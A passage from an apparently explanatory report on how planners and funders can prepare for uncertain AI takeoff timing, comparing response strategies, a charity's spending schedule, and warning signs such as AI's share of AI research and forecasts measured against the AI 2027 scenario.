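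There are four broad ways to respond to the uncertainty, and each has a cost if events go the wrong way.

| Approach | Example | Cost if takeoff is early and fast | Cost if it is late or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what helps at any speed | Independent safety audits | May be far too little | Small |
| Wait for agreed signs | Restrict AI research once AI does half of it | The response may come too late | A misleading sign could trigger needless restrictions |
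| Prepare for the fastest plausible case | Have an emergency plan ready by mid-2027 | Other work suffers, though the plan is ready | Money and credibility wasted on plans that go out of date |
| Keep options open | Draft a law but don't pass it yet | People may not use the option in time | Keeping it ready costs money and attention |

It makes sense to start with measures that help at any takeoff speed, but they can give a false sense of security. An audit, for example, may reveal a danger without giving anyone the power to stop it.

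Sarma and colleagues support tying plans to observable signs but warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people disagree about whether AI has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They would instead treat a sign as a reason to reassess the plan. Reassessing works well if the gaps between milestones last years. If the gaps last months, it could take officials most of the available time, so they should agree beforehand on what they will do if they can't reach a decision.

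Sarma and colleagues compare planning for an early AGI with military planning for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely. Tools built for a hard case often work in easier ones too. The danger is giving up things that can't be replaced. For example, a researcher who abandons a degree because AGI seems two years away may regret it for twenty years.

A charity with $100 million faces a similar choice. If it spends everything in two years, it will have no money left for a takeoff in year ten. If it spends $10 million a year, it will have used only a fifth of its money if ASI arrives after two years. It could instead spend half in the first two years and the rest over the next eight, at just over $6 million a year. That plan isn't the best one for either date, but it uses half the money before an early takeoff and keeps some for a late one.

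The best combination depends on how long each measure takes and how easily people can reverse it. Cheap, slow measures such as training inspectors should start now, even if they may prove unnecessary. Expensive measures that a government can impose within days can wait for a warning sign. Measures that are expensive and slow are the hardest to decide on, and a better forecast would help most with these.

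### Signs worth tracking

Different signs help with the date and the gap, so a planner needs both kinds.

| Sign | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| The length of software projects AI can finish alone | When an AC will arrive |
| The cost of the largest training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Whether progress will continue at its present rate |
| The share of AI research that AI does | How close an SAR is, and whether progress could accelerate |
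| How many colleagues or chips researchers would give up to keep their AI | Labour uplift |
| The growth of computing power for experiments | How much of any acceleration is due to AI |
| AI's progress in fields where data is slow to collect | The gap from SAR to TED-AI |
| Productivity across the economy | The speed of the impact takeoff |

Sarma and colleagues suggest abandoning plans that assume a late arrival once AI either completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test whether AI completes such projects, but they need companies' records to tell how much AI research it has automated.

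A planner can also compare events with a detailed scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised their estimate to about 75% in July, which by the same arithmetic gives a takeoff from about August 2027 to December 2028.

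This method updates both the date and the length of the takeoff, but it assumes that one multiplier applies throughout. Progress before the AC can run at 75% of the scenario's pace and the takeoff can still be much faster or slower than that, because the takeoff depends on feedback loops that may barely have started.

Yearly reviews are too infrequent to track any of these signs if the gaps last months. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the year was over. A planner could check the signs every month and decide in advance how large a change would justify a new plan. A three-month shift in someone's median date shouldn't disrupt a hiring programme, but a sign that the gap from AC to ASI will be six months rather than three years should change almost any plan that was due to start when the AC arrives.
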